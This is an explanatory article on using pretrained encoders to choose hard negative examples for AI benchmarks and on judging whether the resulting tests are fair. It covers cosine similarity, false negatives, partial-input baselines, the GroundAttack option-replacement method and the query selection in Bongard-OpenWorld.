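# Choosing hard negative examples for benchmarks with a pretrained encoder, and when the resulting test is fair

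## What hard negatives are and what a fair test requires

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare AI systems. In many benchmarks, the system must tell a right answer from wrong ones. For example, it may have to decide which of four options answers a question, which of 25 photographs a caption describes, or whether a new picture shows the same concept as six earlier ones. An example that fits the question, caption or concept is called a positive, and one that does not fit is called a negative, or a distractor in a multiple-choice test. A hard negative resembles the positive closely enough that a system or a hurried person might confuse the two.

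Engineers use hard negatives in both training and testing. A retrieval model ranks documents or images against a search text, and it learns how from examples that should rank high and examples that should rank low. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a report on models that search page images, repeats the usual finding that this training is efficient only when the negatives are easy to confuse with correct results. In testing, hard negatives help show whether a system can do the task. The benchmark in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) asks a system to find papers whose ideas could solve a given research problem. Its hard negatives are papers that look relevant but cannot help, so a system that only matches topics will fail.

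Finding hard negatives by hand is slow, so designers often search for them with a pretrained encoder, a trained network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers. The difficulty of the resulting test does not determine whether it is fair.

### The parts of a test item

Few-shot tasks, in which a system learns a concept from a handful of examples, have the most parts. Each item in *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of photographs of people doing things with objects, has a support set of six positive and six negative labelled images, plus a new image called the query. The system has to work out what the positives share and the negatives lack, then decide whether the query shows it. A multiple-choice item usually has no support set, only a question, a positive and some distractors. In retrieval, the query is the search text, and the negatives are everything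 in the collection that does not match it.

The concept "animals are running" is an example from the later benchmark *Bongard-OpenWorld* by Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023). Suppose a designer draws negatives for it at random from a photo collection in which one picture in ten contains an animal. A model that detects animals but not running accepts every positive query and rejects nine in ten negative ones, so it scores 95% when there are equal numbers of each.

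If the negatives are instead sleeping dogs and standing horses, the animal detector accepts everything and drops to 50%, which is chance. But a model that detects only running now scores 100%, so the change has replaced one shortcut (a way to get the right answer without the skill under test) with another. If half the negatives show animals at rest and half show people running, each of these detectors scores 75%, and only a model that requires both an animal and running gets everything right.

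Jiang and colleagues choose their negatives on this principle. They write a concept as a triple of subject, action and object, where the subject is always a person, and they keep the object and change the action. For "ride a bicycle" the negatives show people doing other things with bicycles, and recognising bicycles is no help. (Recognising riding and ignoring the bicycle would still work, since every image in the item has a bicycle in it.)

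In a few-shot task, the negatives also help define the concept. Six pictures of running animals and six negative pictures of furniture fit "animals are running" and "animals" equally well. If the query is a sleeping dog, the item has no single correct answer, and a model that labels it positive hasn't made a mistake. A designer who uses a hard negative as the query therefore needs hard negatives in the support set too.

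### How an encoder chooses negatives

The list of numbers that an encoder produces is an embedding. It is easiest to think of it as an arrow from the origin to a point in space, where training has tended to put similar things in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

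The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the procedure. In this example, the positive is a photograph of dogs running across a field. Its invented embedding is (4, 3), which has length 5. There are four candidate negatives.

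| Candidate negative | Embedding | Length | Dot product with (4, 3) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs asleep in a field | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Children running on a beach | (5, 12) | 13 | 56 | 56/65 = 0.86 |
| A parked car | (12, −5) | 13 | 33 | 33/65 = 0.51 |
| A bowl of soup | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0/25 = 0.00 |

The sleeping dogs are nearest, so they become the hard negative. A designer who wants two would add the running children, which also gives the balanced pair described above. The ranking depends on the measure. Dot product alone would put the running children first because their vector is long.

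In *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, Dutta and Kanungo (2026) compared how well four commercial systems match captions to photographs. They took 5,000 photographs with one caption each, embedded the captions with a general-purpose text encoder and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. For each caption, they used the photographs belonging to the 24 most similar other captions as negatives, so each system had to find the right photograph among 25.

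### What closeness does and does not guarantee

A high cosine similarity means that one particular encoder has placed two things in nearly the same direction. They usually share a topic, some wording or a general look, which is why the method works, but they need not share a meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a sentence encoder. Two long sentences about grant funding, identical except that one adds "very well", have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

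Negated sentences are useful as hard negatives because they are wrong answers that look right. But an example close to the positive can also be a right answer. Suppose the photo collection also contains a picture of galloping horses, which an annotator tagged only "horses", and its embedding is (15, 8). Its cosine similarity to the running dogs is 84/85, or about 0.99. This is higher than the similarity for the sleeping dogs, so the picture enters the test as a negative. It is a false negative, which is an example labelled as a negative that in fact fits. The examples most similar to a positive are other positives, so a nearest-neighbour search will find those the labels missed. Dutta and Kanungo acknowledge that a caption in their test may plausibly describe one of the other photographs.

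A common way to guard against false negatives is to set a ceiling on similarity. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* keeps a training negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. The ceiling removes many false negatives, but it unavoidably removes some of the hardest true negatives too.

Cosine similarities also depend on how the encoder was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear recommender models, which learn embeddings for users and items and predict a user's taste from the dot product of the two. Under one common training objective, a modeller can stretch an axis of the user embeddings and shrink the same axis of the item embeddings by the same factor without changing any prediction, but the cosine similarities between items change. In the table above, shrinking the second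 coordinate to a quarter of its value raises the parked car's similarity from 0.51 to 0.96, above the running children at 0.94. Steck and colleagues show that in the extreme case, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly zero.

Their proof covers only linear models, and under a second common objective the similarities are unique. The result is therefore a reason to be careful with borrowed encoders, but it doesn't prove that their similarities are meaningless. One remedy they propose is to train on cosine similarity directly, which is how OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-known joint encoder for images and text. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) also links the reliability of cosine similarity to the geometry of the particular encoder, and proposes a simple check for it. Anisotropy means that embeddings crowd into a few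 directions, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity, and a score of 0.9 may not mean that two texts are unusually similar.

All these examples use similarity selection, which chooses negatives by their closeness to the positive without using any model's answers. Adversarial filtering runs a model on candidate items and keeps or replaces each one depending on whether the model answers it correctly.

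### Three conditions for a fair test

People who write school and professional exams have worked on fairness for much longer than AI researchers. The American professional standards for testing require that a test reflect the same construct for everyone who takes it and that its scores mean the same thing for everyone (quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025, *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*). A construct is the concept or characteristic a test is designed to measure. The standard example is a mathematics test so wordy that it ends up testing reading (also in the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*).

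For a benchmark whose negatives came from an encoder, that idea turns into three conditions.

1. The items are answerable: the negatives are wrong, and people can tell that they are.
2. The difficulty comes from the target skill, meaning the ability that the benchmark's designers say it measures.
3. No model gains or loses because it is related to the selecting encoder, the one whose similarities decided which negatives went in.

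People have to check that each test item is answerable, because similarity alone can't establish that. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* judges every candidate before using it as a negative. Jiang and colleagues gave each test item in Bongard-HOI to three people and removed the roughly 2.5% on which all three got the query wrong. On the remaining items, people averaged 91.42%, against 55.82% for the best few-shot model of the time. This filter is lenient, since it keeps items that two of the three people got wrong. *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (2023) later reported incorrect labels in the test set that can make its problems very challenging even for humans. Some model answers marked wrong may therefore have been correct.

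AI researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the target skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of it. It recommends measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". A benchmark's name doesn't establish what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracks scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. Negatives chosen by an encoder can also make an item test the wrong skill. If the sleeping dogs are hard to tell from the running ones because the photograph is dark, the item tests recognition in poor light.

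The condition about related models applies only to tests that a model helped build. Suppose the selecting encoder fails to represent the difference between running and sleeping. The nearest neighbours it picks for an image of a running dog will then include many sleeping dogs. A system built on that encoder will struggle with nearly every item, while a system with a different encoder may handle the same items easily. Dutta and Kanungo avoided the most obvious form of this problem by selecting negatives with an encoder that none of their four systems used. They still concede that picking negatives in an embedding space may favour embedding models as a class over language models that process all 25 images at once. Models can be more or less closely related, and it is not always obvious in advance whether being related to the selecting encoder will help or hurt a system.

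Exam designers have a precise way to state the requirement. Write θ for a test taker's ability and g for the group it belongs to. An item treats the groups alike if

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\theta,g)=P(\text{correct}\mid\theta)$$

so that once ability is known, the group adds nothing. Testing specialists call a departure from this differential item functioning. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the rule to HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests: two models with the same ability to refuse should have the same chance of passing an item, whoever built them. A gap in average scores is no violation. On HarmBench closed models average 0.776 and open-weight ones 0.507, and that could simply be a difference in ability. Even a gap that survives matching on ability needs care. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026)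 estimates such leftover effects for families of models and warns that a large one does not by itself show that the item is unfair.

*RankLLM* (2026) counted the questions that single out one family of models, meaning that family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, weighted by the strength of the failing models. It found 246 among 35,550 questions (0.69%), using 30 models. This low rate is reassuring, but it does not carry over to a test in which one encoder picked every negative.

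### Why a low score is not evidence of fairness

A low score alone does not establish any of the three conditions. Suppose a model scores 60% on a yes-or-no test. It may have the target skill in full, while 40% of the labels are wrong. It may lack the skill, guess on four-fifths of the items and solve the rest by a shortcut. It may share the encoder that selected the negatives, and so have to guess on the four-fifths of items where it can't distinguish positive from negative, even though it would do well on negatives chosen any other way. Or the test may be fair, and the model may lack the skill needed for four-fifths of the items and guess on those.

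Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples that current models fail on is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this for adversarial filtering in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered a test of whether one sentence follows from another, on which most of their 18 models had scored between 80% and 90%. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45%. Across their experiments, filtering with strong models tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed, and it disproportionately lowered the scores of models that shared a base with the filtering model.

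## Checking whether the existing negatives give the answer away

Replacing negatives takes work and can introduce new faults, so a designer should first check whether the existing ones are too easy. The usual check is a blind baseline, which runs a model with part of the input hidden and compares its score with chance. In a multiple-choice test about images, the designer hides the question and shows only the image and the options. In a few-shot task, the designer could hide the support set. If the model still scores well above chance, it can find the answer without the hidden part.

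A version that takes less compute uses only a joint encoder such as CLIP. The designer embeds the image and each option, then picks the option with the highest cosine similarity to the image. If this beats chance, the right answers tend to match the images better than the wrong ones do.

Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, tested how well Visual7W's four-option questions could be answered with part of the input withheld. A small neural network trained on only the images and options got 62.4% right, and adding the question raised this only to 65.7%. The annotators had written the wrong options without seeing the images. For "what animal is running?" they might offer a tiger, a lion and a cat, which are all clearly wrong if the photograph shows a dog. The network got 52.9% right from the options alone, because right answers seldom appeared as wrong answers for other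 questions and it could learn which were which. People scored 75.3% without the question and 88.4% with it.

### Easy-Options Bias

Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found the same weakness in six newer benchmarks, three with images (MMStar, RealWorldQA and SEED-Bench) and three with videos (NExT-QA, STAR and Video-MME). Five small vision-language models averaged 51.57% when given only the image or video and the options, and 61.11% when also given the question. CLIP similarity alone reached 42.1%.

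Chance is 20% on NExT-QA, which has five options, and 25% on MMStar, which has four. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of audiovisual art understanding, puts items with different numbers of options on one scale. For accuracy $a$ and $K$ options, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{a-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

which is 0 on average for a guesser and 1 for a perfect score. On NExT-QA, one of the five models, Qwen2.5VL-7B, has an adjusted score of 0.53 without the question and 0.74 with it. On MMStar the figures are 0.20 and 0.50. NExT-QA is therefore the one in more urgent need of new options.

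Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias to visual relevance, meaning that only the right answer matches the image. The CLIP result supports this. But the wording of the options may also have helped models pick the right answer. Their tables include no run with the options alone, and on Visual7W the options alone accounted for most of the blind score.

The problem persists in 2026, even in a benchmark whose designers checked for it. For *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote a visual question benchmark about Polish culture and language by hand. As they worked, they ran 11 models on the items with the questions removed and reviewed multiple-choice items that the models solved more than about 60% of the time. In the finished test, leading models still get 39.5% to 56.0% of the multiple-choice items right without the question, only 5 to 17 percentage points less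 than with it. Random guessing would score 0.38%, because a model gets credit only if it picks the right option in every rotation of the answer order.

### Why "any of five models got it right" overstates the problem

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Easy-Options Bias affects more than 80% of questions, but this figure depends on how they define the bias. A question has the bias under a given model if that model picks the right option without seeing the question. It has Easy-Options Bias overall if at least one model in the set does this, and Total Easy-Options Bias if every model does. With their five models, the share of questions with Easy-Options Bias overall runs from 78.60% on MMStar to 93.72% on RealWorldQA.

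Much of this is luck. As *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned-up collection of visual benchmarks, points out, the chance that at least one of $M$ independent guessers picks the right one of $N$ options is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{M}$$

With four options, at least one of five independent random guessers will be right 76% of the time, so MMStar's 78.60% is barely above chance. With five options, the chance rate is 67%, compared with 84.86% on NExT-QA.

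Average accuracy is a safer measure than the share of items that all five models answer correctly, because correlation between the models doesn't change the average score expected from guessing. The all-model share is 27.17% on NExT-QA, which has five options per item, and 13.66% on MMStar, which has four. Five independent guessers would all be right on 0.032% of five-option items (Zhang and colleagues print 3.2%) and 0.1% of four-option items. But models do not guess independently. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on MMStar. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers across items. Five models with identical guesses would all be right on 20% of five-option items and 25% of four-option items. MMStar's 13.66%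 therefore proves little by itself, while NExT-QA's 27.17% is more than even identical guessers should reach.

Repeated attempts by one model can mislead in the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, includes a run of GPT-6 Astra with the images removed. The model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. It averaged 6.6%, compared with 53.6% when it had the images.

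A designer can find the items that give the answer away by checking which ones a model repeatedly gets right when the options are reordered. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options from 11,990 questions in a Ukrainian exam for judges, in eight random orders. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with 0.2 expected by chance.

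When the answer options appear in only one fixed order, a model's preference for one position can look like knowledge. On part of the same exam, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, apparently above the 25% chance rate. But it had answered A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer more often than any other letter. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculates the score expected from position preference alone by multiplying how often the model picks each position by how often the right answer is there, then adding the products. For Llama, that score is 28.7%.

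### Reading a blind score

A high blind score shows that models could do without the hidden input, but they may still use it when they have it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the second sentence alone was often enough to predict the label. They rewrote the first sentence in 300 such examples so that the right label changed. The model gave the new label 76–90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% for the sixth, so it was mostly using the first sentence. This is only partly reassuring for a benchmark, because when an item can be solved with or without the hidden input, a correct answer doesn't show which way the model solved it.

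Answering correctly without seeing the question can also take real skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the written reasoning of models that were given only the options. The models often tried to guess the missing question. On a grade-school science test, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. Other correct answers relied on shallow cues. One item asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong.

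A low blind score is weaker evidence than a high one:

- **The model may have refused to answer.** With the images removed, one of the three models that Degtiarev and colleagues ran gave no readable answer on 67.5% of MMStar.
- **The shortcut may need a little of the hidden input.** Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained a model on only the second sentence of each pair and got 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%.
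- **The test may contain patterns that a model has yet to learn.** Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a test and scored it on the rest, rotating until they had covered every item. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a video test of spatial reasoning, training raised the blind score from 25.5 to 39.1.
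- **A stronger model may do better.** Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku 4.5 got right in at least five of the eight orders. On the remaining questions, still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The small models that Zhang and colleagues used may likewise understate what today's models can do without the question.

### How GroundAttack replaces the options

Zhang and colleagues propose a repair called GroundAttack, which keeps the image, question and right answer but replaces the wrong options. They applied it to NExT-QA and MMStar.

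1. Qwen2.5VL-7B writes a detailed caption of the image, or of eight frames from the video.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, takes the caption, the question and the right answer and writes 128 wrong options. The prompt tells it to describe things that really appear in the video but don't answer the question.
3. A clustering algorithm, K-means, groups the 128 options into four clusters by their text embeddings, so that the final four are not variations on one idea.
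4. SigLIP, an encoder of the same kind as CLIP, picks the option in each cluster that is closest to the image. For a video, it compares the options with the average of the frame embeddings.

Generating the options for both benchmarks cost $8.75. To separate the effects of the steps, Zhang and colleagues also tried four generated options at random, and the four most similar to the image without clustering. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5VL-7B with the question:

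| Wrong options | NExT-QA | MMStar |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.56% | 62.53% |
| Generated, picked at random | 65.57% | 63.33% |
| Generated, most similar to the image | 51.80% | 52.20% |
| Generated, most similar in each cluster (GroundAttack) | 50.36% | 51.80% |

On NExT-QA, random picking took 14 points off the score, and similarity selection took off another 14. The paper's running text swaps the first two NExT-QA figures and wrongly says that random picking adds little difficulty. On MMStar, the random options were no harder than the originals, even though there were five options instead of four, so similarity selection caused the whole drop. Clustering made little difference to difficulty on either test.

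### Whether lower accuracy means better negatives

Zhang and colleagues treat lower accuracy in their tables as a sign of better negatives, although false negatives lower accuracy too. The prompt to DeepSeek-V3 includes a sample question about what a white dog does after going to a cushion. The right answer is "Smell the black dog", and one of the wrong options is "Walk towards the black dog", which the white dog may well have done before smelling it.

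A more useful sign is how much the question improves accuracy. If new negatives remove a shortcut but leave the items answerable, accuracy should fall further without the question than with it. Each cell below gives accuracy with the question, then without it.

| Model | NExT-QA, original | NExT-QA, GroundAttack | MMStar, original | MMStar, GroundAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 79.56 / 62.31 | 50.36 / 25.58 | 62.53 / 40.00 | 51.80 / 33.13 |
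| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 77.94 / 61.87 | 49.90 / 29.82 | 54.33 / 42.40 | 47.60 / 32.47 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 76.60 / 59.53 | 48.42 / 28.06 | 56.33 / 47.00 | 48.27 / 31.07 |
| ViLA-3B | 61.85 / 50.42 | 37.85 / 28.62 | 40.53 / 39.60 | 29.87 / 25.40 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 59.55 / 52.14 | 25.80 / 18.41 | 49.33 / 42.46 | 30.60 / 21.67 |

On NExT-QA, seeing the question raised Qwen2.5VL-7B's accuracy by 17 points before GroundAttack and by 25 points after. The gain also grew for Qwen2.5VL-3B and MiniCPM-V2.6, but not for the two weakest models, one of which fell slightly below chance without the question. This is good evidence that GroundAttack removed much of the shortcut in NExT-QA.

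The MMStar results are less clear. The benefit grew for four models but shrank for Qwen2.5VL-7B, the best of the five. Part of the fall in blind accuracy comes from the fifth option, which lowers chance accuracy from 25% to 20%. After adjusting for chance, Qwen2.5VL-7B's blind score fell only from 0.20 to 0.16.

These figures can't show that people can answer the new items. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human study and relied on manual inspection and the drop in bias. Some of the fall from 79.56% to 50.36% may therefore come from questions that no longer have a single right answer.

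Chao and colleagues did test people after their own repair of Visual7W, eight years earlier. They gave each question six new wrong options: three right answers to similar questions and three right answers to other questions about the same image. They needed both kinds because, with only the same-image options, a network that never saw the image scored 84% by using the question. Replacing the original wrong options with all six lowered the network's score without the question from 62.4% to 23.6%, and its score with both image and question from 65.7% to 52.0%. People still averaged 84.1% on a sample of 1,000 items, against 88.4% before, although they now had seven options instead of four. Faulty items can therefore explain only a small part of the network's drop.

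## Choosing hard examples for few-shot tasks

If a few-shot test is too easy, its designer can choose harder negatives, a harder query or a harder support set, and each change tests something different. Suppose the concept is again "animals are running". If the negatives are sleeping dogs, a system has to notice the running as well as the animals. If the query is a crab running across sand, the system has to recognise the concept in an example unlike those it learned from. If the six positives are all dark or blurred, it has to learn from poor examples of the concept.

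Bongard-HOI has hard negatives, and Bongard-OpenWorld adds hard queries. Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-Meta-Dataset++*, built a benchmark of hard support sets.

### Hard negatives from labels

Jiang and colleagues chose the hard negatives for Bongard-HOI using action labels instead of an encoder. The labels came from HAKE, a collection of photographs labeled with what people are doing to objects, covering 80 kinds of object and 117 actions. For each concept, they gathered one pool of images that show it and another that show the same object with a different action. They then drew the support set and the query from these pools at random, so a negative query is as close to the concept as the negatives in the support set. They also cropped each image around a single interaction, because one photograph might show someone riding a bicycle and someone else pushing one.

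Two different labels can fit the same picture. HAKE has separate labels for scratching a cat and petting a cat, which look alike in a photograph. A picture of someone eating a carrot usually also shows them holding it, which makes it a false negative for "hold carrot". Jiang and colleagues merged the two cat labels, and where one action implied another, they kept only the more salient one. For bananas, they split "hold" into two labels, depending on whether the person is about to eat. The closer two labels are in meaning, the more likely it is that one picture fits both, so selecting by label has the same problem as selecting by embedding.

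The advantage of using labels is that there is no selecting encoder, so no system can gain or lose by being related to it. The drawback is that every image contains the object, so a system can ignore it. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this. Its method has a vision-language model describe each image, then searches for a short logical rule that separates the positives from the negatives. For "carrying surfboard", the search with one model and 20 examples found the rule that somebody is holding something, which fitted 96% of the examples without mentioning a surfboard. With 100 examples, it found a rule that included the surfboard. A few negatives of people carrying other things would have ruled out the first rule much sooner.

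To test whether recognising interactions was enough, Jiang and colleagues built what they call an oracle, using a detector trained on every interaction in the benchmark, including those in the test set. The oracle listed the interactions detected in the positives, removed any that also appeared in the negatives, and took the most common remaining one as the concept. It then checked the query for that concept. It scored 62.46%, far below the human average.

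Jiang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark requires abilities beyond perception. The oracle's low score is weak evidence for that, because its procedure would always find the concept if given perfect detections and correct labels. The score mainly reflects the detector's errors on the photographs.

Better encoders have since raised scores a great deal. ProtoNet, a standard few-shot learner, averages the embeddings of each side of the support set and gives the query the label of the nearer average. Wu and colleagues report that it scored 58.3% on Bongard-HOI with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 71.3% with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. In 2025, the best system Wüst and colleagues tested combined InternVL3-8B, a small open model, with their rule search and scored 77.7%. The best score from prompting a model directly was 69.0%.

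### Hard queries in Bongard-OpenWorld

Bongard-OpenWorld has about 1,010 problems, each with its own concept. Wu and colleagues took most of the concepts from the captions of web images and had annotators write the rest, such as "a building in US capital". They then built each problem in four stages.

1. ChatGPT expanded the concept into ten sentences that keep it and add other details. It also wrote ten sentences that each drop one part of the concept.
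2. Annotators chose some of these sentences, searched the web for matching images and assembled six positives and six negatives.
3. From the unused sentences, they gathered candidate images for a positive query and a negative query.
4. CLIP embedded all the images. The candidate farthest from the mean of the positives became the positive query, and a similar rule picked the negative query.

In the paper, "distractors" refers to the details added to the positives in the first stage, such as a river below a flying bird, rather than to wrong answers.

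The prompt to ChatGPT produces negatives that miss different parts of the concept. For "bird fly", the sample sentences include one about a bird building a nest and one about an airplane flying over mountains. This variety protects against shortcuts better than Bongard-HOI does, but the annotators chose which sentences to use, so an individual problem may have only one kind of negative.

Wu and colleagues call the last stage "adversarial query selection". It actually selects queries by similarity, but the distances it uses are very close to those one simple classifier uses to answer.

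### Why the query rule defeats a nearest-mean classifier

The classifier in question compares the query's average cosine similarity to the positives with its average similarity to the negatives, and picks the side with the higher average. Suppose every embedding has length 1. Cosine similarity is then just a dot product, and the average similarity of a query $q$ to the positives is $q\cdot p$, where $p$ is the mean of the positives. The squared distance between the query and that mean is

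$$\lVert q-p\rVert^2 = 1+\lVert p\rVert^2-2\,q\cdot p$$

Since $p$ is the same for every candidate, the candidate farthest from $p$ has the lowest $q\cdot p$. The rule therefore picks the positive query that gives the classifier the least evidence for the right answer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The mean of the positives is (0.8, 0.4) and the mean of the negatives is (0.6, 0.6).

| Candidate positive query | Embedding | Distance from mean of positives | Average similarity to positives | Average similarity to negatives | Classifier's answer |
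|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs running on grass | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.84 | Positive (right) |
| Horses galloping | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Positive (right) |
| A crab running across sand | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 | Negative (wrong) |

If the designer picked a candidate at random, the classifier would be right two times out of three. But the rule always picks the crab, so the classifier gets this problem wrong. This won't happen in every problem, because the farthest candidate may be even farther from the negatives. But hard negatives keep the two means close together, so a small shift is often enough to change the classifier's answer.

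Wu and colleagues ran this classifier on the 200 test problems, each with two queries. With OpenCLIP embeddings it got 42 of 400 answers right, or 10.5%. With DINO and DINOv2, encoders trained on images without labels or captions, it scored 15.0% and 14.8%. Poor embeddings or closely overlapping negatives would lower accuracy only to about 50%, the chance level, so most of the fall below that must come from the choice of queries. The DINO results also show that queries with untypical CLIP embeddings usually have untypical embeddings in other encoders too.

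A score far below chance should worry a benchmark's designer, because a system could do well by reversing the classifier's answers. With OpenCLIP, reversing every answer would give a score of 89.5%, almost as high as people's. The learners that Wu and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own training problems never came close to that score, so they evidently hadn't learned to do this, but a future system might.

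Picking the farthest candidate also tends to select mislabelled images. A photograph wrongly labelled "animals are running" will often lie far from the real examples, just as an unlabelled positive often lies close to them in a search for hard negatives. Suppose that 5% of candidates are mislabelled, each problem has five candidates, and a mislabelled one is always the farthest. Then $1-0.95^5$, or 23%, of the problems would get a mislabelled query. Wu and colleagues had participants flag and repair faulty problems afterwards, and the human score of 91% shows that most queries are sound. But when Wüst and colleagues examined their systems' failures on the benchmark, they found "numerous annotation errors".

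Wu and colleagues give no scores for a version with randomly chosen queries, so we don't know how much harder the CLIP step made the benchmark for stronger systems. Their only ablation of the step is a set of pictures illustrating that, without it, it is easy to find an image like the query in the support set. A designer who adopts the rule should keep the unused candidates, so that a random-query version can be made with almost no extra work.

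### Scores on Bongard-OpenWorld since 2023

The best system in the original paper, SNAIL, scored 64.0%, against 91.0% for people. SNAIL is a few-shot learner built on a transformer, here used with an OpenCLIP encoder and extra training in writing captions. GPT-4, given image captions from another model, scored 63.8%. GPT-4V, given the images themselves, scored only 54.0%.

By November 2025, Qwen3-VL-30B, an open vision-language model, had reached 68.5% in tests by Wüst and colleagues. Their rule search slightly lowered the model's score on this benchmark. They blame the annotation errors, because a strict search will find a rule that fits a mislabelled example, and that rule then fails on the query.

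GPT-4.1 has the highest score, 72.7%. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought*, obtained it by showing the model the twelve labelled images one at a time, as earlier turns of a conversation. (They list GPT-4V's original score as 64.0%, but that was SNAIL's score.) When they ran GPT-4.1 without the twelve images, it scored 46.6%. A few-shot test needs this blind baseline, and the result suggests that the queries alone do not reveal the answer.

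The 72.7% rests on only 88 queries. Wu and colleagues had published web links to the images, and by 2026 all 14 images still loaded for just 44 of the 200 test problems. Links do not have to fail often to cause this. If each one has a 90% chance of still working, only $0.9^{14}$, or 23%, of the problems remain complete. With so few queries, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.727\times0.273}{88}}=0.047$$

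or 4.7 percentage points. GPT-4.1's lead over Qwen3-VL-30B is smaller than that and could easily be luck. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, so its score probably understates what the leading models of late 2026 can do. On the classic hand-drawn Bongard problems, which these photographic benchmarks imitate, a system built on Claude solved 51 of 99 in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), more than the average person.

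Scores also depend on whether a model sees the queries together or one at a time. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2024), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, give a model both queries at once and ask which side each belongs to. The model only has to decide which query fits the concept better. That can be easier than judging one image alone, so scores from the two formats are not directly comparable.

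### Whether the CLIP step held back CLIP-based learners

The queries were chosen with CLIP, so learners built on a similar encoder might do worse. Wu and colleagues tested four learners with OpenCLIP and with an encoder trained on ImageNet-22K, the full version of ImageNet. The table shows their accuracy without the extra training in captions.

| Learner | ImageNet-22K | OpenCLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
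| SNAIL | 60.5% | 61.3% | +0.8 |
| MetaOptNet | 56.8% | 58.0% | +1.2 |
| ProtoNet | 57.5% | 58.3% | +0.8 |
| Meta-Baseline | 56.5% | 55.3% | −1.2 |

None of these differences means much. On 400 queries, a score near 60% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/400}$, or about 2.4 points. Two encoders that answer the same queries can be compared a little more precisely, because only the queries that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If that happens on 30% of queries, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.3/400}$, or 2.7 points, and a 95% interval extends more than five points either way. The results show no sign of a penalty, but the interval for SNAIL runs from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of about 6.1, so a fairly large penalty can't be ruled out.

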